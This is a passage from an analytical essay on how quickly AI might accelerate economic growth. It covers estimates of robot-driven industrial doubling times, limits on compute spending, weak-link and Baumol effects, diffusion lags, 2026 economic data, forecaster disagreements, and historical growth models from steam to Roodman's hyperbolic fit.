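### Factories that build factories

With full automation, growth depends on how fast the economy can reproduce its own equipment. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on US industry to estimate that output could double roughly every year. This agrees with earlier estimates, including a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought.

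Binder explains the calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*. It uses government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steelmaking, for example, needs ore, coal, electricity and machinery, and making machinery needs steel. Combined with data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, the tables give the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together if all output goes into new capital. Binder assumes full automation but no other advance in technology. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* lists the results:

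| Assumptions | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 14 months |
| The economy has to build the robots and computers that replace labour | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with equipment running as intensively as in an emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |

(The growth rates are compounded continuously.)

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could double. A humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to make and works around the clock at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing, the economy would double in just over two years with factories and equipment used as intensively as they are today. Most of that time goes into reproducing the factories, machines and power stations that the robots work with.

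Binder considers several things that could slow this growth. Worse ore deposits would have only a small effect, with the extra equipment needed to mine metals such as copper and zinc lowering the growth rate by about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem because building enough capital to make the economy four times larger would largely exhaust the reserves, and growth on solar or nuclear power would be slower. Construction delays also matter more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years in an unfinished factory could otherwise have grown about fivefold. Binder thinks robots could reduce building times to between three and six months. The best human crews are already close to this, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

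Saving matters more than any of these. Binder estimates that moderate saving would lengthen the doubling time to about two years, but the simple formula gives a longer time. With 5 percent depreciation, a maximum growth rate of 0.79 corresponds to 0.84 units of output per unit of capital. Saving 30 percent of that output gives growth of about 20 percent a year and a doubling time of about three and a half years, four times the headline figure. To double in two years, the economy would have to save nearly half its output. Growth of 20 percent would still be extraordinary, but it depends on people choosing to reinvest. One reader of Binder's post asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied, correctly, that arms races and ideological projects have no natural limit, though growth for those purposes sounds less attractive.

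The most important technical doubt came from another reader, who thought that leading-edge chip production, a very complex industry with long lead times, could well hold everything back. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital required, and that a larger industry can compensate for long lead times. But his calculation can't settle the question. He said that he had not examined chips in detail, and that the problem might not show up in the tables because they group chips into a broader sector.

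An economy also can't reach its maximum rate immediately. Today's economy produces too many services and consumer goods and too little heavy machinery, and Binder expects that mix to take several years to change. Machinery and metals could double in months, while utilities would be slowest. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder adds other ways to speed up production, such as cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long, and reaches a central estimate of four to eight months. He calls these a "grab bag" of effects, each with its own uncertainties, so the one-year figure is easier to defend.

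All these estimates assume that capable robots already exist. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts production in 2025 at roughly 16,000 humanoids, doubling every six months. At that pace it would reach about a billion a year after eight years, but fast growth from such a small base is weak evidence about the later doublings. Human engineers and factory workers are also behind the current growth. Robots would contribute much to making more robots only after many capable ones were in use.

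Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. He concedes that they may be right about that, but says it is a claim about technology, not economics. This is a good point if "full" means literally every task, but an economy where people still do 5 percent of the necessary tasks may grow much more like today's than like a fully automated one.

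### How soon the money runs out

Estevao (2026) writes in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that AI investment already accounts for a large share of US economic growth. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. These figures show that money is going into the feedback loop, but they don't show that AI is raising output, because building a data centre adds to measured output even if nobody ever uses it.

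Spending on AI itself has grown much faster than this. Anthropic's compute spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the company's compute spending would exceed world output, roughly $120 trillion a year, in under six years.

A broader starting point gives a similar result. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information-processing equipment at about $0.5 trillion in 2024. If that spending tripled every year, it would reach 5 percent of world output in a little over two years and all of world output in five. The $0.5 trillion includes some non-AI spending and excludes other countries, but the exact starting figure makes little difference. Even if it were ten times too high, tripling every year would make up the difference in about two years.

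There are two replies. First, computing gets cheaper as chips improve, so compute can triple without spending tripling. Second, AI may raise output, leaving more money to spend. The table shows how much each reply helps if compute keeps tripling every year. The 40 percent improvement in chips and the growth rates are illustrative.

| Assumptions | Years until spending exceeds world output |
|---|---|
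| Chip prices and world output stay constant | 5 |
| A dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year | 7 |
| The same, and world output grows 20 percent a year | 9 |
| The same, but world output doubles every year | 79 |

Cheaper chips would delay the limit only slightly, and so would even an unprecedented 20 percent growth in output. The limit is far off only if output grows almost as fast as in Binder's calculation. Tripling will therefore almost certainly end within a decade unless production is close to fully automated by then. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that the world will "run out of GDP" among the best arguments against acceleration.

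Compute would keep growing after that, but more slowly. If AI spending levels off at 5 percent of world output, its growth will match that of the economy. With output growing 2 percent a year and a dollar buying 40 percent more computing each year, compute would grow by about 43 percent a year instead of tripling. With output growing 20 percent, it would grow by 68 percent. Until now, compute has grown mainly because AI has taken a larger share of the economy, which can happen only once. Once that share levels off, compute growth depends on better chips and a larger economy, the parts of the loop that AI has to strengthen for the process to continue.

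The slowdown will probably begin well before spending reaches any such limit. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, look at the returns and then decide on the next than to pay for a thousandfold expansion in one step. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. As lead times get longer, each tenfold step takes more time. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* puts recent growth in compute at about fivefold a year, expects it to slow within about two years, and thinks it may have slowed already.

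### Revenue and expectations

In the company-level loop, better models attract more customers, whose payments already cover some of the cost of the next chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. But investors fund most of these companies' budgets, based on what they expect AI to earn later. The loop in which AI raises national output, which then funds more AI, has barely started, and the loop in which robots build more robots hasn't started.

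This makes the present loop less stable than one that runs on revenue. Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual revenue, and investors lend it $20 billion because they expect that revenue to triple. If revenue only doubles, the growth is excellent by normal standards, but revenue is $10 billion less than the lenders expected. They may lend less the following year, and the company may have to buy fewer chips even though its models and sales have improved. Revenue above expectations has the opposite effect.

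Revenue is also a poor measure of how much AI is worth to society. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a while. The answers implied that users benefit by much more than the companies earn from them. Competition between AI companies can widen this gap by lowering prices, which helps AI spread but leaves the companies with less money for chips. Users' gains can still pay for AI later, for example if a hospital saves money by using AI and then buys more of it, but that takes longer and depends on what the hospital does with the savings.

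## Why gains in capability reach the economy slowly

The loop through the economy depends on how much AI raises output, and in 2026 that effect is still hard to find in national statistics. This is partly because nearly every product requires many different tasks, and speeding up some of them helps less than one might expect. The other reason is that firms take time to change how they work.

### Two tasks that can't replace each other

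Suppose a construction firm spends half its working hours designing houses and half building them. Every house needs both, because design can't substitute for construction. If AI takes over all the design work and the designers become builders, the firm can complete twice as many houses, but no more than that, however good AI gets at design.

The arithmetic is the same as for the two training steps of which AI could improve only one. If the stubborn task takes a share *s* of the effort and everything else becomes *x* times as productive, output rises by the factor

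1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*x*)

| Share of effort in the stubborn task | Other tasks 10 times as productive | 100 times | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5 percent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the top row, a second tenfold improvement in AI adds almost nothing to output, while in the 5 percent row it more than doubles output. The value of a more capable AI therefore depends on how much work it leaves for people.

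The example generously assumes that every designer can retrain as a builder. If none could, the firm would have plenty of free designs but build no more houses than before. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, raises output by only 19 percent. That is well short of a doubling, as one would expect if freed resources can't all move to the remaining tasks.

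Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* uses computers to illustrate weak links. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Software, another of his examples, makes up about 2 percent of US output, so even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

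That last calculation covers only an increase in what software already does. Software that can also keep a company's accounts or drive a truck removes other weak links, whose shares of output are not included in the 2 percent. Most of AI's potential effect on growth comes from taking over such additional tasks.

### Baumol's cost disease

The standard model of weak links in AI and growth comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. It builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but a barber's wage has to compete with wages in more productive industries, so haircuts become more expensive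 relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Uneven productivity growth can slow the economy's growth even if no industry slows down. Suppose an economy starts with half its workers in each of two industries and needs the products of both in fixed proportions. Productivity rises 10 percent a year in the first industry and 1 percent in the second. Workers must move to the second industry to keep the products in proportion, so growth in output per worker falls from about 5 percent a year toward 1 percent.

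| Year | Share of workers in the fast industry | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 10 | 30 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 25 | 11 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 50 | 1 percent | 1.1 percent |

An industry that improves quickly eventually needs so few workers that further improvements save almost nothing. Growth then depends, as Aghion and colleagues put it, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

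This helps explain a puzzle about past automation. In an earlier model by Joseph Zeira, growth in output per person equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of tasks that machines don't do. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, automating a third of tasks gives 1.5 percent growth, and automating half gives 2 percent. Machines have been taking over tasks for at least 200 years, so in this model both growth and the share of income going to the owners of machines should have kept rising. But both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

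Aghion and colleagues show how Baumol's effect can limit the economic gains from automation. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, but tasks already automated keep getting cheaper and take a smaller share of spending. If the two effects balance, growth stays steady and capital's share stays well below 100 percent, even when machines do nearly everything. Likewise, if some steps in research remain hard to improve, they can prevent explosive growth.

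The fit with history is a good reason to take weak links seriously and to doubt that automation by itself raises growth. But people had plenty of tasks left to do throughout that history, so it is much weaker evidence about what happens when few or none remain.

### If the stubborn share keeps shrinking

The 20-fold limit applies only while the share of work that AI cannot do stays at 5 percent. If AI later becomes able to do half of that work, the limit rises to 40-fold. If every automated task becomes free immediately and people get no better at the rest, output is 1/*s* times its original level, where *s* is the share of work not yet automated. Growth in output then depends on the pace of automation.

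In one version, AI automates 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so the last tasks take much longer to automate than the first. In the other, it automates 1 percent of the original tasks each year until none are left.

| Year | Output, automating 2 percent of remaining tasks a year | Output, automating 1 point of all tasks a year | Growth over the next year in the latter case |
|---|---|---|---|
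| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 percent |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 percent |
| 50 | 2.7 | 2 | 2 percent |
| 80 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.3 percent |
| 90 | 6.2 | 10 | 11 percent |
| 95 | 6.8 | 20 | 25 percent |
| 99 | 7.4 | 100 | no limit |

If AI automates 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays at about 2 percent. If it instead automates one percentage point of all tasks each year, growth stays below 2 percent for about 50 years and then rises ever more steeply. The first 50 points of automation only double output, and the four points between years 95 and 99 multiply it by five. AI could therefore have a small early effect on the economy and a very large later one even if the pace of automation never increases.

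Both versions reach the same output in year 80. Which one is more accurate depends on whether the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first, and nobody can learn that by watching the first tasks be automated.

Gains are also delayed because machines needn't be much better than people when they take over a task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds in US data that, within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Most of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes later. A machine that starts out level with a worker and improves 3 percent a year faster is only a third more productive than the worker after ten years, but 19 times as productive after a century.

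The forecast that output will be about 4 percent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100, comes from this model, and other assumptions give very different dates. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog critical of the paper, notes that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he or she thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti imagine. The model helps show what kind of path to expect, but the dates depend largely on assumptions about automation.

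Jones's own expectation lies between two extremes. In the journal version of his essay, he describes one future in which AI greatly accelerates growth over the next 25 to 30 years and another in which it continues business as usual. He thinks both are possible and that the truth probably lies somewhere between them. If AI eventually automates almost all the weak links, growth might exceed 5 percent a year. He also warns that weak links may bring the risks forward even as they delay the benefits, because damaging a single link can be very costly. An AI that is superhuman only at software could already help someone attack the financial system. (Jones completed the article before Anthropic approached him about a job. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026.)

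### Explosive growth before full automation

A permanent weak link eventually slows growth again, but a long boom may come first. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accepts that the slowest task determines the long-run growth rate, but its simulations show that partial automation could produce decades of double-digit growth before bottlenecks slow it. The housing arithmetic makes this plausible, since output can rise 20-fold if only 5 percent of the work resists automation, which is enough for 31 years of growth at 10 percent.

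In Epoch AI's own economic model, growth responds even faster and can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. That is hard to reconcile with strict weak links. If 30 percent of the work became free and the rest stayed the same, output would rise by at most 43 percent, which is about two years of growth at 20 percent. For the boom to last longer, automation would have to keep spreading, or other inputs would have to substitute for the tasks that people still do. The result surprised Epoch AI's researchers, who consider it too aggressive.

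So the weak-link argument allows for rapid growth within this century, but only if AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, which is more than a model that excels at only a few can do.

### How long diffusion takes

People may keep doing a task for years after AI can do it cheaply. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications of them, and adopting those applications. Limits on speed differ at each stage, so a sudden advance in a laboratory needn't cause sudden change elsewhere.

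An insurance company, for example, might find that a new model can assess claims as well as its staff. The company would still have to connect the model to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and reorganise the work. Until it trusted the results, employees would check each assessment. If checking takes 40 percent as long as doing the assessment, the company can process at most 2.5 times as many claims with the same staff, so checking itself limits the gain. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu as saying that AI requires "a lot of detailed babysitting". Acemoglu sees little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

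The word "normal" has misled some readers. The 2025 essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and it rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani argue that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology, but that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Kapoor and colleagues are starting a research organisation to study these bottlenecks and the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

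They contrast this with what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence would remove such bottlenecks. A more moderate reply is that AI could shorten the lag without eliminating it. AI could do some of the work of adapting software and procedures, and new firms could organise themselves around it from the start instead of waiting for old ones to change. Neither would help much where customers or regulators have to learn from experience to trust it. Steam and electricity took decades to reorganise production. AI may well be faster, but unless it is extremely fast, the time it takes to spread would still matter over ten years.

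### What economic data show in 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI's economic effects for the Federal Reserve Board, mostly in June. AI adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The clearest effects come from building data centres, which has sharply increased investment and raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Effects on jobs look small and somewhat mixed. Productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues think the likely causes predate the spread of generative AI.

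Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis examined 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, they found a surge in talk about AI productivity but no surge in the productivity itself.

Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) had seen no effect on productivity either. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent over three years, which is nearly half a percentage point a year, about the same as Cowen's guess. The survey doesn't show whether they expect a level effect or a growth effect.

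These data count against the view that AI has already transformed the economy, but they are weak evidence about its eventual effect. Even if AI had made all software development free, national output would rise by only about 2 percent, because software makes up 2 percent of it. That rise would be spread over several years, and a normal change in the business cycle could hide it. We would expect a small effect in 2026 whether weak links are delaying a large gain or no large gain is coming.

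Many economists admit that they know little about what AI is doing. Lichtenberg's *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026) reports that over 200 of them called in July, with the support of 16 Nobel laureates, for urgent work to understand it.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The low end dates from 2024, when Acemoglu forecast a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares this with a forecast from the same year by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs and got a central estimate of about 0.7 percentage points *per year*. Both forecasts are now mainly of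 historical interest because their inputs describe much weaker AI than today's.

More recent sceptics accept higher growth estimates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas (2026) take growth of 4 to 5 percent as their baseline and note that even this would be massive. They ask readers to convert growth rates into income levels. At 16.6 percent a year, Americans would be ten times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. Growth also wouldn't jump to that rate overnight. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 25 percent over the next ten to produce the same tenfold gain within 15 years.

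This argument is a useful caution for anyone who treats double-digit growth as a modest acceleration, but it doesn't show that such growth is impossible. Moll and Imas limit it to the near future and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

If growth stayed at Moll and Imas's figure of 4.5 percent, the economy would be 44 percent larger after 15 years than it would be with 2 percent growth, six times as large by 2100, and about 127 times as large after two centuries. They don't predict that growth will stay that high for so long. But someone can share their doubts about double-digit growth and still expect AI's later effects to be far larger than its early ones.

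Moll has also bet against explosive growth in the near term. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive growth, against $240,000 from Moll and one other. At those odds, betting on explosive growth pays on average if its probability is above 20 percent. MacAskill's side might require a higher probability, because the winnings would matter less to people whom the boom had already made rich.

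Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by a sceptic who took part in *The Great Inflection*, describes how little the two groups have changed their views. Economists almost uniformly expect growth below 3 percent a year, while people in the AI industry expect much more, possibly as much as 30 percent. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median answer was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. The participants then exchanged arguments and were rewarded for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median was 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25 percent.

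In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either. The Asterisk essay concludes that the arguments are weak and that people's forecasts depend mainly on their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI. In the model by Jones and Tonetti, for example, some assumptions send growth past 20 percent and towards infinity, while others leave it at its current rate. Two people can use a model like that to find exactly where they disagree, but it doesn't give either of them much reason to change their mind.

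The tournament also shows that the camps disagree about more than timing, because the question covered 78 years. But the question was about the speed of growth, not the size of AI's eventual effect. The answer would still be no if the economy grew 5 percent a year until 2100, even though it would then be about nine times the size of one that grew 2 percent a year.

### Delay or ceiling

Slow adoption, the need to check AI's work and tasks that nobody has yet automated mostly delay AI's economic effects. They can easily make a forecast for 2033 or 2041 wrong, but they matter much less over 200 years unless they last.

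Anyone who doubts that AI's eventual effect will be large has to argue that some share *s* of the work will stay with people permanently. Law might require it, or customers might prefer it, as many people may always want a human teacher or priest. If productivity in those tasks keeps growing at the baseline's 2 percent a year and everything else becomes practically free, the economy ends up 1/*s* times the size of the baseline, and that ratio stops growing.

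| Share of work that stays with people permanently | Eventual size relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | 2 |
| 20 percent | 5 |
| 5 percent | 20 |

With a permanent weak link, AI therefore raises the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate, but the increase can be very large. If 5 percent of the work stays with people, the eventual gap in output is more than seven times as large as the gap from an extra half point of growth over two centuries. AI's long-run effect on output would be small only if most of today's work stayed permanently beyond its reach. Moll and Imas don't argue that it will, and neither do Jones or Narayanan and Kapoor.

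## What past transformations suggest about the time scale

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and for the next 60 years steam added almost nothing to British productivity. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam engines and railways added each year to growth in output per worker. The estimates include both investment in engines and track and the falling cost of the power and transport they supplied.

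| Period | Steam's contribution to growth (percentage points a year) | Share of steam's total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 2 percent |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 3 percent |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 19 percent |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 36 percent |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 40 percent |

Together, these contributions raised output per worker by about 23 percent over 150 years, and only a twentieth of that came before 1830.

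Early steam engines spread slowly because they burned so much coal. In 1830, water still supplied as much power as steam. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a high-pressure engine could do with 5 pounds in the mid-19th century and 2 pounds in the early 20th. But high-pressure engines required better boilers, and textile mills couldn't use them profitably until the 1840s. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine.

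For electricity in the United States, the lag was about 40 years from the first commercial power stations, according to the economic historian Paul David. It took that long because factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines to suit the work. Many owners didn't make this change until it was worth building a new factory.

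AI should shorten the time a technology takes to improve much more than the time firms take to adapt to it. The cost of a steam horsepower fell about eightfold between 1760 and 1910, whereas AI's algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year. Firms still have to reorganise around AI, as they did for electricity.

Reorganising also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes ten off production to redesign how the firm works. Its measured output falls by 10 percent, because statisticians don't count a better way of working as output. When the redesign is finished, output might rise to 20 percent above its starting level. The statistics then overstate productivity growth, because they leave out the earlier investment that made the rise possible. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and rise the productivity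 J-curve. It is a good reason not to conclude much from flat productivity figures in a technology's early years. But measured output also dips at a firm whose redesign fails, so a dip isn't evidence that a rise will follow.

Steam and electricity show that a technology can have tiny effects for decades and much larger ones later, but not that the effects keep growing for centuries. Steam's measured contribution was already shrinking after 1870, and 23 percent is a modest level effect. Crafts leaves out spillovers, such as the effect of steamships on trade, and doesn't estimate how fast Britain would have grown without steam, so the true effect could be considerably larger.

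### Did steam feed on itself?

Early steam engines pumped water out of mines, including the coal mines that supplied their fuel. Cheaper steam power therefore made coal cheaper, which further lowered the cost of steam power.

This feedback loop was real but probably weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pumping made up a tenth of the cost of coal, and coal made up half the cost of steam power. A 1 percent fall in the cost of steam power would then lead to a further fall of 0.05 percent, far below the 1 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The loop would make any improvement only about 5 percent larger.

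The steam engine also depended on people to improve it. The engineer Arthur Woolf pioneered the use of high-pressure steam in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, and progress sped up after 1850, once physicists had explained how engines turn heat into work. AI would be different in kind if it could do both Woolf's job and the physicists'. If it only helped people do those jobs, that might not be enough to change long-run growth. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and by Jones's figures long-run growth stayed the same.

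### More people, more ideas

The older loop that Open Philanthropy thinks AI would restore ran from people to ideas to output and back to people. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modelled it by assuming that everyone can use a new idea and that living standards stay near subsistence. The growth rate of the population then rises with its size:

*growth rate* = *s* × *population*^*B*

Here *s* is a constant. In the earlier growth model, *p* equals 1 + *B*, so any *B* above zero leads to infinity in finite time. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that Kremer got a *B* of about 1.2 from population estimates covering the million years up to 1960. At that value, doubling the population more than doubles its growth rate.

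Isolated places offer a rough test of the model. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) recounts two of Kremer's examples. Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years, and the small population of Flinders Island died out. Both cases fit the model, but two islands are very little evidence, and Kremer thought such losses of knowledge mattered little for the world.

Birth rates later fell, and world population growth has halved since its peak of 2.1 percent a year in 1968. Von Foerster and colleagues had forecast that population would become infinite in 2026, and they named the day, Friday, 13 November. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they meant it as a joke.

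Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that falling birth rates explain why economic growth accelerated for 10,000 years and then held steady for 150 years in the leading economies. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if ideas get harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth constant. Growth can accelerate only if higher output also leads to a larger population, as it once did.

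This is the best historical argument that AI could restart the acceleration, because it explains why the acceleration stopped. But it depends on the assumption that AI can replace human researchers, which we can't test with ancient population figures.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) finds that three modes of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, fit two million years of estimated world output well. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, and output grew about a hundred times as fast in each mode as in the one before.

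Hanson puts the current doubling time at 15 years. If each mode of growth doubles a hundred times as fast as the one before, the doubling time was roughly 1,500 years for farming and 150,000 for hunting, and would be about 55 days for the next mode. Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days might appear within the next century. A few months before the paper's first version, he had estimated in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years. The top of that range is more than 25 times as long as 55 days, but two past transitions can't be expected to give a much more precise estimate.

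A series of separate growth modes can also reach infinity in finite time, as Roodman notes. If each mode lasts eight doublings (a 256-fold increase), the industrial mode takes 120 years, the next takes 14 months and the one after that about four days. Infinitely many modes would fit into a little over 121 years.

### An infinite economy in 2047

Roodman fitted one equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At the start of that period, about four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each. As in Kremer's model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The equation also includes random shocks, such as plagues, whose effects carry forward, and a constant for depreciation. The estimate of *B*, the exponent on the economy's size, is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent.

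Roodman uses a simple example to show why growth accelerates in such models. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input grows by four units, from two to six, and output rises to 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much the economy spends on research.

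Starting from 2019, Roodman's median path for world output reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. Under his equation, the chance of never getting there is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, a figure that is useless as a real-world probability, as Roodman would agree. He reads the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies there, and as a hint that the world economy is less stable than it looks. The instability could also lead to collapse. In one version of a related model, growth uses up natural resources, and output explodes and then falls to zero.

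The equation also fits poorly in the period with the best data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than on at least 90 percent of the paths Roodman simulated from earlier data, and growth since 1960 has accelerated less than the model predicts. The same method gives a median explosion date of 2175 when applied to population, but when it is applied to income per person, the median path explodes by 6600 BCE.

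The 2047 date implies faster recent growth than the world economy has had. Without shocks and depreciation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. For that to equal 28 years in 2019, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 percent a year. Using the actual rate moves the date to about 2069, and even that assumes growth will start accelerating again, which it hasn't done for decades.

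### Can ancient data tell a curve from a few jumps?

The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

These numbers look like steady acceleration until about 1975, but the early ones are partly guesswork. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that we can use them to tell steady acceleration from a few separate jumps.

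In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel writes that population figures for most of the world are guesses even between 1500 and 1800. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's equation to population data up to 1700, the plausible range for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth.

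The surge after 1500 may also have had causes that won't recur. Potatoes and maize from the Americas fed more people in Europe and Asia. Garfinkel also cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that industry took off in England because a trade boom had raised wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal was available to run them. On this view, growth sped up because several conditions came together, which a larger world population didn't guarantee.

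Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that if output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have meant a 13,000-fold increase, far more than even very rough data allow. So growth must have sped up at some point between the first farms and the industrial revolution. Christiano concedes that this depends heavily on the figure for the year 0. If that figure is wrong and output only doubled by 1500, the implied earlier increase is about 100-fold, which is believable.

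Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. But Roodman also found separate jumps quite plausible, and thought they might all be in the past. *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the feedback story, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

Garfinkel finds it about as plausible that growth accelerated in jumps as that it followed a smooth curve. That seems right, though the choice between the two readings affects forecasts less than one might expect. As Christiano points out, growth has sped up before on either reading, and might do so again. The readings differ more on what would cause another acceleration. On a smooth curve, acceleration is the normal result of a larger economy. If growth comes in jumps, something new has to cause the next one, and AI is only a candidate.

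### A baseline with fewer people

The case that AI could have large effects after 200 years doesn't depend on any of this, because falling birth rates might be enough to support it. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, so the world's population may eventually shrink, leaving fewer people to come up with new ideas. Jones shows that when population shrinks in standard growth models, income per person approaches a ceiling. If research effort falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's level.

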